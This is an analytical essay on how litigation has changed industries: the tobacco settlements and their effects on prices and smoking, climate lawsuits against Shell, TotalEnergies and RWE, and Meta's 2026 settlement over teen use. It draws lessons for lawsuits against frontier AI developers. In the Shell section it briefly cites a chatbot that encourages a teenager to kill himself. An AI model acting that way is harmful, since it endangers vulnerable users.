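The tobacco industry refused to settle until 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, made a deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi's Tobacco Suit Delayed 5 Weeks* reported that in a second deal a year later, Liggett agreed to state publicly that smoking causes lung cancer and to give the attorneys general documents and witnesses to use against its competitors. Mississippi's chief justice, who wanted to stop Moore's suit, warned that if enough defendants settled to escape their legal bills, the rest might have to settle too.

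In June 1997 the large tobacco companies agreed to a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. They would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return Congress would protect them from punitive damages and class actions. Congress dropped the protections and raised the price, and the companies withdrew their support. The bill failed in the Senate in 1998. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the settlement that eventually replaced the 1997 deal "much watered-down".

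While Congress argued, the four states closest to a verdict settled separately:

| State | Settled | Amount | How far the case had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | July 1997 | $3.6bn | Trial days away |
| Florida | August 1997 | $11.3bn | Most experts questioned |
| Texas | January 1998 | $15.3bn | Most experts questioned |
| Minnesota | May 1998 | $6.6bn | Trial nearly over |

Mississippi's settlement gave it more than it had asked for in court, which surprised the industry's own lawyers. The agreement also had a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles a plaintiff to any better terms the defendant later agrees with someone else. Florida and Texas had such clauses too, and after Minnesota settled on better terms, Florida's total rose by about $1.7 billion and Texas's by about $2.3 billion. These clauses make it safer for a plaintiff to settle early, but they also make the defendant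 bargain harder with later plaintiffs, since it must extend any better terms to the earlier ones. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states contains similar terms.

The remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The companies promised the states $206 billion over the first 25 years and annual payments after that. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise, paid product placement in films and any advertising aimed at young people. They also closed their two main trade associations and stopped lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking.

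No state had won a verdict, and each state's share of the settlement depended only loosely on the strength of its case. A court had dismissed Iowa's suit, yet Iowa's share of the settlement was about 90% of its share of the country's smoking-related medical costs. Alabama had never sued, because its lawyers thought the claims were bad law, and its share of the settlement was 108% of its share of those costs. Once enough cases threaten a company, it wants to end all of them together, and it will pay even plaintiffs who have lost to get everyone to sign. Simple arithmetic that treats the lawsuits as independent leaves out this effect.

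Small cigarette makers that stayed out of the settlement would have had no payments to make, so they could have undercut the companies that signed. The settlement therefore gave each state a financial reason to pass a law on non-signers, and by October 2000 all 46 had done so. Under these laws, a non-signer must either join the agreement or put a sum per cigarette similar to what signers pay into an escrow account, which covers any future judgment against the company. The company can recover the money after 25 years. The laws also applied to new companies, even though they could not have misled anyone in the past.

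### Who paid

The annual payments depend on sales. Leaving out inflation and some smaller adjustments, the rule is:

payment = scheduled payment × (1 − 0.98 × share of sales lost since 1997)

If cigarette sales fall by 10%, the companies' settlement payments fall by 9.8%. The settlement therefore works like a tax on each pack, which the companies can pass on to their customers. Most of a fixed sum would have come from shareholders, because the companies would have owed the same amount whatever prices they charged.

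The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they had signed. According to *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004), the average price rose by 73 cents between 1998 and 1999, or 64 cents after extra coupons and promotions. The settlements cost the companies about 40 cents a pack, according to the same paper. Other economists put the cost as high as 62 cents, which is still less than the increase. *Just passing through* (Lillard and Sfekas, 2013) found that in the years when companies made these payments, prices rose by more than the taxes and payments combined. By contrast, *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* found that an ordinary cigarette tax of $1 raised prices by about 90 cents in American supermarkets and drug stores between 2001 and 2011.

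So smokers appear to have paid more than the full cost of the settlement, possibly because competition weakened. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (Ciliberto and Kuminoff, 2010) studied sales of 291 cigarette products at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1993 to 2002. It calculated what prices would have been under six models of how the companies compete. Before the settlement, during a price war, actual prices were far below all six predictions. Afterwards they matched a model in which the companies acted together and planned ahead. The paper concludes only that the data are consistent with collusion, and its result comes from one city and assumes that companies foresaw future prices perfectly. Collusion is still plausible, because the settlement gave every large company the same new cost on the same day, and so an excuse to raise prices together.

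Cigarette makers' shareholders did well after the settlement. Sloan and colleagues calculated that $100 invested in the companies at the start of 1999 was worth $162 by the end of 2002, compared with $112 in similar industries and $73 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The companies' domestic profits also rose above their earlier trend, although their average was about the same as in 1990–98. These comparisons cannot show what would have happened without the lawsuits. Fear of the lawsuits may have held share prices down in 1998, in which case part of the gain was a recovery as that fear eased, and the wider market was falling after the dot-com boom. Still, if the settlement was supposed to punish shareholders, these figures show little sign that it did.

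The companies were wrong to expect the settlement to end most of the legal danger, because it still allowed individual smokers to sue and class actions to proceed. Juries that had just read about a $200 billion settlement began to award unprecedented sums, including $28 billion to a single Californian smoker in 2002. Courts reduced or threw out most of the largest awards, and hers ended at $13.8 million. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion, and the company said it might miss its next payment to the states. Several states had already sold bonds backed by those payments, and the bonds lost 20% of their value. The states now needed the industry they had sued to stay solvent, at least until the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the judgment.

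### Did people smoke less?

Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, modeled people's decisions to smoke using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by 5% among those in between. Most of the effect came from higher prices, though other measures also seem to have influenced younger smokers.

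The effect on pregnant women was much smaller. Levy and Meara, in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking*, examined records of 10 million births between January 1996 and February 2000. Earlier research implied that a 45-cent price increase, or about 21%, would reduce smoking in pregnancy by 7% to 21%. About 13% of pregnant women smoked before the settlement, and that share fell by only 0.3 percentage points, a relative fall of about 2%, according to the NBER's *Did the 1998 Master Settlement Affect Prenatal Smoking?* (2011). The drop in percentage points was twice as large for pregnant teenagers. Women who still smoked during pregnancy in 1998 may have been those least able to stop.

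The two results are compatible. The birth records end fifteen months after the settlement, while Sloan and Trogdon's data run to 2002, when a pack cost over a dollar more than in 1997, excluding tax increases. A nationwide settlement is good for public health, but its effect is hard to measure. Prices rose everywhere at once, so neither study had an unaffected state for comparison, and Levy and Meara could only test whether smoking fell faster than its earlier trend.

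Even a modest fall in smoking is worth a great deal. In *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, Gruber, Hartman and colleagues (2002) valued the longer lives that Massachusetts could expect by 2025 at about $65 billion, compared with $4 billion in payments to the state. They had worked for Massachusetts as experts in its lawsuit. Their estimate also assumed that smoking would fall by 11% to 13%, but it fell by less among most adults. Even if the true effect were a third of that prediction, the health gain would still be worth about five times the payments.

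The states spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. In 1999 the leaders of the National Governors Association promised to put a significant portion into health care, education, children's programmes and help for people who wanted to quit (*Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost*, Journal of the National Cancer Institute, 2004). From 2000 to 2005 the states allocated $56 billion in payments and bond proceeds, of which 3.5% went to tobacco control and 23% to budget shortfalls. Tennessee used all its money to balance the budget, and Kentucky set aside half of its share for tobacco farmers.

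The settlement reserved some money for an anti-smoking foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, which reports that youth smoking fell from 23% in 2000 to 2% in 2022. Taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed to that decline, so the foundation deserves credit for only part of it.

### Marketing changed and cigarettes did not

Spending on cigarette marketing rose by more than 60% after the settlement, and critics in Congress cited the increase as proof that the limits had failed. Viscusi and Hersch broke down the total and reached a different conclusion. The amounts below are in 2005 dollars.

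| Type of spending | 1998 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, coupons and free packs | $6.1bn | $12.2bn |
| All other marketing | $1.9bn | $0.8bn |
| Billboards and transport (part of "all other") | $401m | $10m |
| Magazines (part of "all other") | $337m | $45m |

The companies stopped almost all the outdoor advertising that the settlement banned, and advertising in the ordinary sense fell by about 60%. They put the money into price cuts, which the settlement allowed. These partly reversed the price increase that was discouraging people from smoking. An AI company under a similarly specific order would probably also obey it and look for another way to get the same customers.

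The settlement did not strengthen the largest companies' hold on the market, although some economists had feared it would. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, was 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005. A monopoly would score 10,000. Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both years. Two large companies merged in between, and if one counts them as a single company throughout, concentration fell. Makers of cheap brands gained customers despite the escrow laws. These figures don't rule out collusion over prices, since companies can raise prices together without changing their market shares.

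The settlement set no limits on nicotine or tar, and a company that invented a harmless cigarette would have owed the same payment on every pack. Between 1998 and 2005, the market share of the lowest-tar cigarettes fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. Congress did not give the FDA authority over what goes into a cigarette until 2009, twelve years after the failed national deal that would have granted it. Viscusi and Hersch see that law as the culmination of what the lawsuits began. If they are right, the lawsuits did eventually affect the product, but only through a statute. For AI, the comparable result would be a settlement that restricted how companies advertise chatbots to teenagers but not how they train the models.

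### Outside the United States

Foreign governments also sued tobacco companies in American courts, and lost. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine sued, as the American states had, for the cost of treating their own smokers. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected their claims because the harm to a government that pays for health care was too indirect. American states had faced the same argument, but most settled before a higher court could rule on it. Canada and the European Community sued in New York over untaxed, smuggled cigarettes. The courts dismissed those claims under an old rule that one country's courts do not enforce another's tax laws.

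A lawsuit could produce results even if it failed in court. In 2004, Philip Morris signed an agreement with the European Community that committed it to pay about $1.25 billion and control where its cigarettes went. According to *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling*, cigarette seizures in Italy then fell dramatically and legal sales rose. Authorities there had also stepped up investigations and customs work, so the lawsuits were only part of the cause.

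Canada's provinces had more success suing in their own courts. In 2000 British Columbia passed a law that let it sue cigarette makers directly for health costs and prove those costs with statistics. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005, the other provinces passed similar ones, and Ontario's courts accepted jurisdiction over the manufacturers' foreign parent companies. Meanwhile, smokers in Quebec won a class action started in 1998. When an appeal court upheld their award of around C$15 billion in March 2019, the three main Canadian manufacturers asked an Ontario court for protection from their creditors, which froze every tobacco suit in the country for six years. In March 2025 the court approved a plan worth about C$32.5 billion, with most of the money going to the provinces and territories. Much of it will come from the companies' future profits, so these governments also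 have a financial interest in cigarette sales. Health groups complained that the plan did nothing to reduce smoking.

The American settlement gave Canadians no legal rights, but Minnesota's files were public, so lawyers anywhere could use them. Documents are probably easier to use in another legal system than judgments are, which matters to plaintiffs in Toronto or Amsterdam who hope a Californian case against an AI company will help them.

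Critics also feared that the companies would make up their American losses by selling more abroad. The settlement covered only American sales, and it required only different packaging for exported cigarettes. Sloan and colleagues found that exports fell after 1998, and faster than their earlier trend. This is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems, because American companies were moving production to cheaper countries, and a cigarette made in Poland for sale in Poland doesn't appear in American export figures. The European action against smuggling would also have reduced exports. *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* describes an industry that turned to poorer countries as sales declined in rich ones, while its total profits kept growing. This shift had much larger causes than the settlement, mainly population growth, and no study discussed here shows that the settlement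 sped it up, though the settlement did nothing to slow it. In 2008 the owner of Philip Morris made its foreign business a separate company, which also made that business's profits harder for American juries to reach.

### Taxing and regulating without a legislature

Viscusi and Hersch mainly object to who made these decisions. A legislature normally has to vote to raise a tax, and a regulator has to publish new rules and hear objections to them. Here a small group of attorneys general and company lawyers secretly negotiated both a tax and a set of regulations. Smokers and future competitors would pay, but neither group was represented, and the future competitors had done nothing wrong. William Pryor, then Alabama's deputy attorney general, had made a similar point when he advised his state not to sue. He wrote that if Alabama wanted a higher tobacco tax, its legislature should pass one.

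Defenders reply that the normal process was not working. In *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, Sloan and Trogdon note that the industry's influence had long kept tobacco laws from passing in Congress and the states. They suggest that the lawsuits weakened that influence, and some evidence supports this. If legislatures had already been taxing cigarettes as much as they wanted to, they should have cut cigarette taxes once the settlement raised prices. Instead, they increased those taxes. In *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, Trogdon and Sloan (2006) estimate that the litigation made state cigarette taxes about 10 cents a pack higher. Their earlier paper used beer taxes as a comparison, since brewers had not faced a similar wave of lawsuits, and found no such rise in beer taxes. States also needed money in those years and may have found an unpopular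 industry easier to tax. Still, elected legislators freely chose to raise cigarette prices further, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the settlement overrode what voters wanted.

The reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about competitors. Legislatures voted for the escrow laws, but their states risked losing settlement money if they refused. A deal between the states and the three or four largest AI developers could easily include a similar charge on companies that did not sign, and the developers would have good reason to ask for one. Canada's provinces avoided part of the problem by passing laws to authorise their suits before filing them, although the companies and governments still worked out the final terms in confidential mediation.

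## What have climate lawsuits changed at companies?

Many climate lawsuits are a closer test than the tobacco settlements of whether courts would tell a frontier AI developer what to build. The plaintiffs ask a judge to interfere with a company's main product, for example by making an oil company sell less oil, whereas the tobacco settlements did not change the cigarette itself. Climate campaigners have also sued in far more countries. *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), an annual review from the London School of Economics, counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025, including 2,078 in the United States.

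That total includes suits against governments, complaints to regulators and cases brought to stop climate policies. Since 2015, claimants have filed 434 strategic cases against companies, apparently to advance climate action, more than 50 of them in 2025. Setzer and Higham judge the aim from who sued, whom they sued and what they asked for, and accept that they may sometimes misread it.

### Damages, cuts and false claims

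| Claim | What claimants want | Filed 2015–2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for climate change | Money for harm that the company's emissions helped cause | At least 43 | No damages |
| Orders to cut emissions | A change in company-wide policy, often a percentage cut by a set date | At least 25 | No order to cut emissions in force |
| False environmental claims | An end to misleading statements, sometimes with compensation | At least 226, some against governments | Claimants won more than 65% of decided cases |

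By June 2026, no claim for damages or for an order to cut emissions had succeeded on both the law and the facts. But courts have become more willing to hear such claims. Before 2020, courts had examined the evidence in only one. Since then, they have given significant preliminary rulings in 30 cases and let half of them proceed.

A preliminary win means only that the claim could succeed if the claimants prove their facts, but in the United States it can lead to discovery, where the company has to hand over internal documents. City and state governments have brought most of the 30-odd American damages suits, and many of these accuse oil companies of deceiving the public about their products. Some have reached discovery. The US Supreme Court has agreed to decide in *Suncor v. Boulder* whether one of the suits can go ahead under state law, and a ruling against Boulder could defeat the others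 too.

Brazilian courts have awarded damages for climate harm caused by illegal deforestation. In February 2026, a judge ordered a man who had cleared about 145 hectares of Amazon rainforest to restore the land and pay about $423,000. The judge calculated that sum by pricing the 84,681 tonnes of carbon dioxide released at $5 a tonne. Because the clearing was already a crime, the judge did not have to decide whether a lawful business had acted wrongfully. Oil companies, carmakers and AI developers, by contrast, are mostly allowed to do what they do.

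### Why suits over false claims do better

Consumer law already forbids companies to mislead their customers. To decide whether an advertisement is misleading, a judge compares it with the evidence, as judges have long done with advertisements for medicines and food. The claimants don't have to trace a flood back to one company's emissions, and the judge doesn't have to choose how fast an economy should give up oil.

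In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies, the French oil company, had misled consumers by claiming to be a major player in the energy transition and to be aiming for carbon neutrality while it expanded oil and gas production. Setzer and Higham call this the first court ruling to hold a major multinational oil company liable for misleading environmental claims. TotalEnergies could comply without producing any less oil. Another reason these lawsuits succeed is that judges find it easier to grant a remedy that places little burden on the defendant.

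The 65% success rate covers only cases with a recorded outcome, and results vary by country. American consumers who brought class actions over "green" products have usually lost. An Australian court dismissed a shareholder group's claim that the gas company Santos had misled investors with its net-zero plan, and the group has appealed.

Some of these suits changed what companies sold or said. In January 2025 a Brazilian consumer group, IDEC, demanded information about a scheme in which passengers of the airline GOL paid to offset their flights' emissions. It emerged that GOL had kept selling digital tokens for carbon credits after the body that certified the credits banned the practice. GOL ended the scheme and deleted its publicity. IDEC still sued, asking for at least 5 million reais (nearly $1 million) and a ban on new schemes until an independent auditor had checked them. In Australia,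 EnergyAustralia settled a similar case by apologising to customers.

Claimants filed 31 of these cases in 2025, fewer than they used to. Companies may have become more careful about what they claim, or campaigners may fear that more suits will put companies off climate work altogether. Setzer and Higham say it is too early to tell. They also describe "greenhushing", in which companies stop talking about their environmental efforts and sometimes abandon them. Frontier developers publish a good deal about their safety testing, much of it voluntarily. Suits over false safety claims could make those publications more accurate but also shorter.

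### Milieudefensie v. Shell

In April 2019, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, six other groups and thousands of individuals sued Shell in the Netherlands to change its core business. Their lawyer, Roger Cox, had already helped win *Urgenda*, the case in which Dutch courts ordered the government to cut national emissions faster. He argued that the unwritten duty of care in Dutch civil law also required a company to cut its emissions faster.

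The main question in the dispute was whose emissions counted. Companies report emissions in three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company releases itself, scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with its business, including those from customers using its products. For oil products, scope 3 is typically 70% to 90% of the total.

In May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ruled that Shell had a duty to reduce its contribution to climate change (Loyens & Loeff, *Case analysis*). It ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. Shell had to make that cut in its own operations and use its best efforts to achieve it among its suppliers and customers. The order took effect immediately, even though Shell appealed.

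The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, including those of its customers. But it found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a company like Shell should cut them. It also accepted that Shell was already on course to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, so there was no breach to prevent there. According to *Klimaatzaak* (2026), Shell's account of the case, the judges found that an order would not reduce global emissions because other companies would take over Shell's sales.

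An AI developer could use both of the main arguments, saying that experts disagree about how much testing a new model needs and that customers would go to a competitor if a court held its model back. The second argument is weaker when the complaint concerns harm to particular users than when it concerns carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever sold the fuel. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself is dangerous whatever other companies sell.

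Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held its hearing on 22 May 2026. Cox argued that the appeal judges had used a broad standard to decide whether Shell had a duty, but a much narrower one to decide what the duty required (Milieudefensie, 2026). The group said the duty was too open-ended without a figure. Shell replied that lawmakers should set limits on companies (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026) and that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026).

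Before the Supreme Court rules, an independent adviser, the Advocate General, publishes an opinion, which the court often follows. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expected the opinion between October 2026 and March 2027 and the judgment in the middle of 2027. No news of an opinion had appeared by early December 2026. The Supreme Court reviews questions of law and the quality of the lower court's reasoning, so if Milieudefensie wins, another appeal court may still have to settle the percentage. By then Shell would have less than three years to meet a 2030 target that the claimants first asked for in 2019. A frontier AI model would be out of use before a case this slow ended.

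Milieudefensie has started a second case against Shell, which grew out of a remark in the appeal judgment it lost. The judges wrote that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but that they did not have to decide the point. In spring 2026 the group asked a court in Amsterdam to decide it. According to Roessingh and colleagues, it wants the court to stop Shell producing from any field where the final investment decision came after 1 January 2022, and to order emissions cuts between 2030 and 2050. A ban on new fields needs no percentage, so it avoids the problem that got the first order overturned.

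The group also wants to stop Shell from selling those fields, because Shell could otherwise comply by selling them to another company. In 2021 Shell sold its oilfields in the Permian Basin of Texas to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion, which removed their emissions from Shell's total while the wells kept producing.

Shell has moved its headquarters to London since the first case began, so the Amsterdam court must decide whether it has jurisdiction before it can proceed. Milieudefensie argues that it can sue in any Dutch court because climate change causes damage throughout the Netherlands. Roessingh and colleagues, who work for a Dutch corporate law firm, warn that this reasoning would let campaigners sue any company in the world in the Netherlands. The warning is reasonable, since every country suffers from climate change and every large company contributes to it. Most claims against AI companies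 concern an identifiable person in an identifiable place, so they do not need such a broad theory. In *Background of the Shell litigation*, Loyens & Loeff expected Shell to file its defence later in 2026.

### A Peruvian farmer and two German carmakers

German courts have gone furthest in examining a damages claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that has never operated in Peru. He asked it to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, because RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions was roughly 0.5%. The precedent mattered to RWE more than the money, which came to about €17,000.

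A lower court dismissed the case, but in 2017 the appeal court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence, and in 2022 judges and experts travelled to Huaraz. Lliuya lost in May 2025. The court's expert had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. The judges ruled that this risk was too low for his claim to succeed, so he would have lost whether or not climate change had made a flood more likely. The court also confirmed that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm on the other side of the world.

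The ruling therefore gave later claimants a legal principle to use, but it also showed them the risk of basing a claim on a flood that hasn't happened yet. Farmers from Sindh in Pakistan have since sued RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials in Germany over floods in 2022 that ruined their livelihoods. They don't have to predict a flood, but they still have to show how much the companies' emissions contributed to the ones in 2022.

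Claimants who wanted German carmakers to change their products did worse. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, asked the courts to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling new petrol and diesel cars after 2030 and to cap the emissions of the cars they sold before then. In March 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed both cases. It reasoned that lawmakers had already regulated transport emissions extensively, and that courts should not treat conduct those rules allow as unlawful. The court held that only the legislature could give each company a carbon budget.

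Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) calls these German rulings the first final judgments by a top European civil court on whether companies have a civil duty to cut emissions. They conflict with the Dutch appeal ruling, which did not treat compliance with regulation as a complete defence. If the German reasoning spread, a detailed statute on frontier models could protect AI developers from lawsuits over anything the statute permits. A court following the same reasoning would have less reason to reject lawsuits where lawmakers have written few rules.

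### The Paris order

About three weeks after Setzer and Higham's June review, a French court issued an order against the oil company TotalEnergies. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies to publish a plan that identifies serious risks their business poses to human rights and the environment, and sets out measures to prevent them. Four campaign groups and the City of Paris argued that TotalEnergies' plan was incomplete because it left out emissions from people burning its fuel.

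On 25 June 2026 the court agreed, reasoning in its summary that anyone who extracts, refines and sells a barrel of oil makes its combustion inevitable (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026*, 2026). It gave TotalEnergies six months to add the resulting emissions to its plan, along with measures to address them. The company's own reports helped the claimants. The judges pointed out that TotalEnergies had published its scope 3 emissions since 2016 and could easily quantify them (Columbia Law School, *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy*).

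The claimants had also asked for cuts in production and limits on new projects. The judges refused, holding that they could check whether a plan met the law's requirements but could not write the company's strategy or set its target. TotalEnergies (2026) noted this part of the ruling "with satisfaction". The company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), but an appeal does not automatically suspend the order. The court set no fine for missing the deadline. It will take up the case again at a hearing on 21 January 2027, and must then decide how far it can judge whether the new measures are good enough.

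The French judges could enforce their statute without inventing a standard because it required companies to produce a plan. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. A suit under that law might make a developer complete its framework or follow it. Judging by the French example, it would be much less likely to make the developer test for longer than planned.

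### How arguments cross borders

The Paris court supported its view of scope 3 with a UK Supreme Court ruling on an oil project in Surrey, a European Court of Human Rights ruling on Norway, and the Hague judgment against Milieudefensie. A court's reasoning in a case that one claimant loses can therefore still help another claimant.

Claimants suing companies have borrowed many arguments from suits against governments. Setzer and Higham used a language model to search 25 cases seeking changes in company policy, and found that claimants had cited rulings on national climate policy in more than 70% of them. At least half of the decisions in these cases cited such rulings too. In December 2025 a Swiss court agreed to hear a claim by four Indonesian islanders against the cement maker Holcim. The court relied partly on a case that older Swiss women had won against their government at the European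 Court of Human Rights. The islanders want damages and a 43% cut in Holcim's emissions by 2030.

Citations show that lawyers found an argument useful, but not that it changed the result. Deutsche Umwelthilfe had a strong precedent in a 2021 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court that made lawmakers strengthen the national climate law. It still lost against the carmakers, because a duty that binds a legislature does not automatically bind a company. Delay in one country can also cause delay in another. A Belgian court accepted jurisdiction over a farmer's claim against TotalEnergies, then paused the case to wait for the French courts, although it said it would reach its own decision.

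Some claimants combine legal ideas from several countries. More than 100 Filipinos are suing Shell in London over a December 2021 typhoon. They draw on the earlier climate cases and on English rulings about when a parent company is liable for harm abroad. In its second suit, Milieudefensie borrows a principle from the International Court of Justice, which said in 2025 that a state cannot escape its share of responsibility by pointing to other states. The group wants Dutch judges to apply this principle to Shell, which would help answer the argument that competitors would supply the oil anyway.

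### What share prices measure

If investors think that a lawsuit will cost a company money, its shares should fall when they hear about it. Economists test this with an event study. They use the months before the news to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern when the news came out:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

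Suppose an oil company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day someone sues it, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by about 0.6%. If they fall by 1.0%, the difference of −0.4% is the abnormal return. A single result like this is weak evidence of the lawsuit's effect, because oil shares often move by more than 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. Those unrelated movements should largely cancel out in an average over many lawsuits.

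In *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2024), Sato, Gostlow and Higham studied 108 climate lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021. Share returns fell by an average of 0.41% after a new filing or a decision against the company. For the "Carbon Majors", mainly the world's largest fossil fuel producers, returns fell by 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after a decision against them. For a company worth $200 billion, those falls would be about $1.1 billion and $3 billion.

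Investors reacted more strongly to cases that used a new legal argument or were filed in a new jurisdiction. This supports suing in several countries, since investors seem to learn more from the first case in a jurisdiction than from later ones there. It also suggests that the effect fades as lawsuits become routine.

A fall in the share price shows that investors expect lower profits, but not why. They may expect legal bills, damages, or a court order that makes the company change. They may also be wrong, and no oil company has yet paid such damages. Managers can respond by cutting emissions, or by hiring better lawyers and lobbying for protection. New Zealand's government has already decided to legislate against such claims. The study therefore supports the idea that lawsuits put pressure on companies through their investors, but evidence of how companies responded has to come from their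 investments, production and emissions.

### What happened to production and emissions

Shell is the best case to examine because a court order to cut its emissions was in force for three and a half years. In October 2021, five months after the District Court's ruling, Shell announced that it would halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016. It says it is on track. Investors and governments were also pressing for cuts, but the timing suggests that the ruling had some influence.

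Those operations produce less than a tenth of the emissions connected with Shell's business. In March 2024, while the order was still in force, Shell made its plans for the rest less ambitious. It weakened its 2030 target for carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, and dropped its 2035 target. It also added an ambition to cut the emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15% to 20% by 2030. Shell changed most where it had direct control and where cuts threatened its sales least.

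TotalEnergies was planning to increase production by about 3% a year when it lost a climate lawsuit in Paris, according to Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill 'Vigilance' Duty on Climate*. The court's order does not require it to change that plan.

Campaigners have had more direct success against production by suing the governments that approve it. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three North Sea oilfields in a case about the environmental assessments required before such approvals (Green 2026). In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green finds both advances and setbacks in the court's reasoning. A government that loses on such grounds can often carry out a better assessment and approve the project again. In Australia, a New South Wales appeal court struck down a 22-year extension for a coal mine in July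 2025 because planners had not considered how climate change would affect the surrounding area. That case has gone to the country's highest court.

These judges only had to find that an official had approved a project without the required assessment, which left the company without a valid permit. They did not have to decide how much oil or coal a company may sell. Most governments do not require a permit to train or release a frontier model, so opponents of a release usually have no approval to challenge. They can challenge permits for the data centres that developers depend on, and Setzer and Higham expect new climate cases in areas including the emissions from powering large data centres.

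## What brought Meta to settle with the states?

In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed with American states to limit how long teenagers can use its apps. Juries in two states had already found against it, and a third jury was hearing evidence. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses some revenue each time a teenager reaches the limit. By comparison, no climate claimant has yet made an oil company sell less oil. The Meta settlement is the closest test so far of whether lawsuits in many courts can change a technology company's product, although all of these courts were American.

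### Three juries

Thousands of families and school districts have sued social media companies, claiming that the apps are addictive and harm children. Judges have gathered many of these cases into two coordinated proceedings, one in California's state courts and one in federal court in Oakland.

The first bellwether trial ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for the rest. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta's share was about $4.2 million, and it was taking in around $650 million a day from advertising. But 2,000 similar losses would cost it more than $8 billion.

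New Mexico sued Meta alone, in state court. In the same month as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties. State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, so the total can grow with the number of people a company misleads. On 6 August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people.

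School districts had meanwhile obtained their own settlements. By early August, TikTok was also completing deals to avoid three more trials, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation* (2026).

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led it. About two dozen other states claimed that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and a psychologist, among others. Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, began testifying on the afternoon of 25 August and was due back the next morning. Instead, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers spent that morning questioning the lawyers about a settlement, the Daily Journal reported. She entered it as a consent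 judgment the same day.

### What Meta must do

Meta must block under-18s after two hours a day across all its apps, and between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Messaging and watching videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, mute most notifications during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and that the judgment forbids it to make misleading statements about its safety features. Meta has until late February 2027 to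 make most of these changes, so nobody can measure their effect yet.

The limits work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Within a year, it must check the age of every user in the states that signed. A method it buys from another company may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods may make more mistakes at first. If Meta has not checked a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager.

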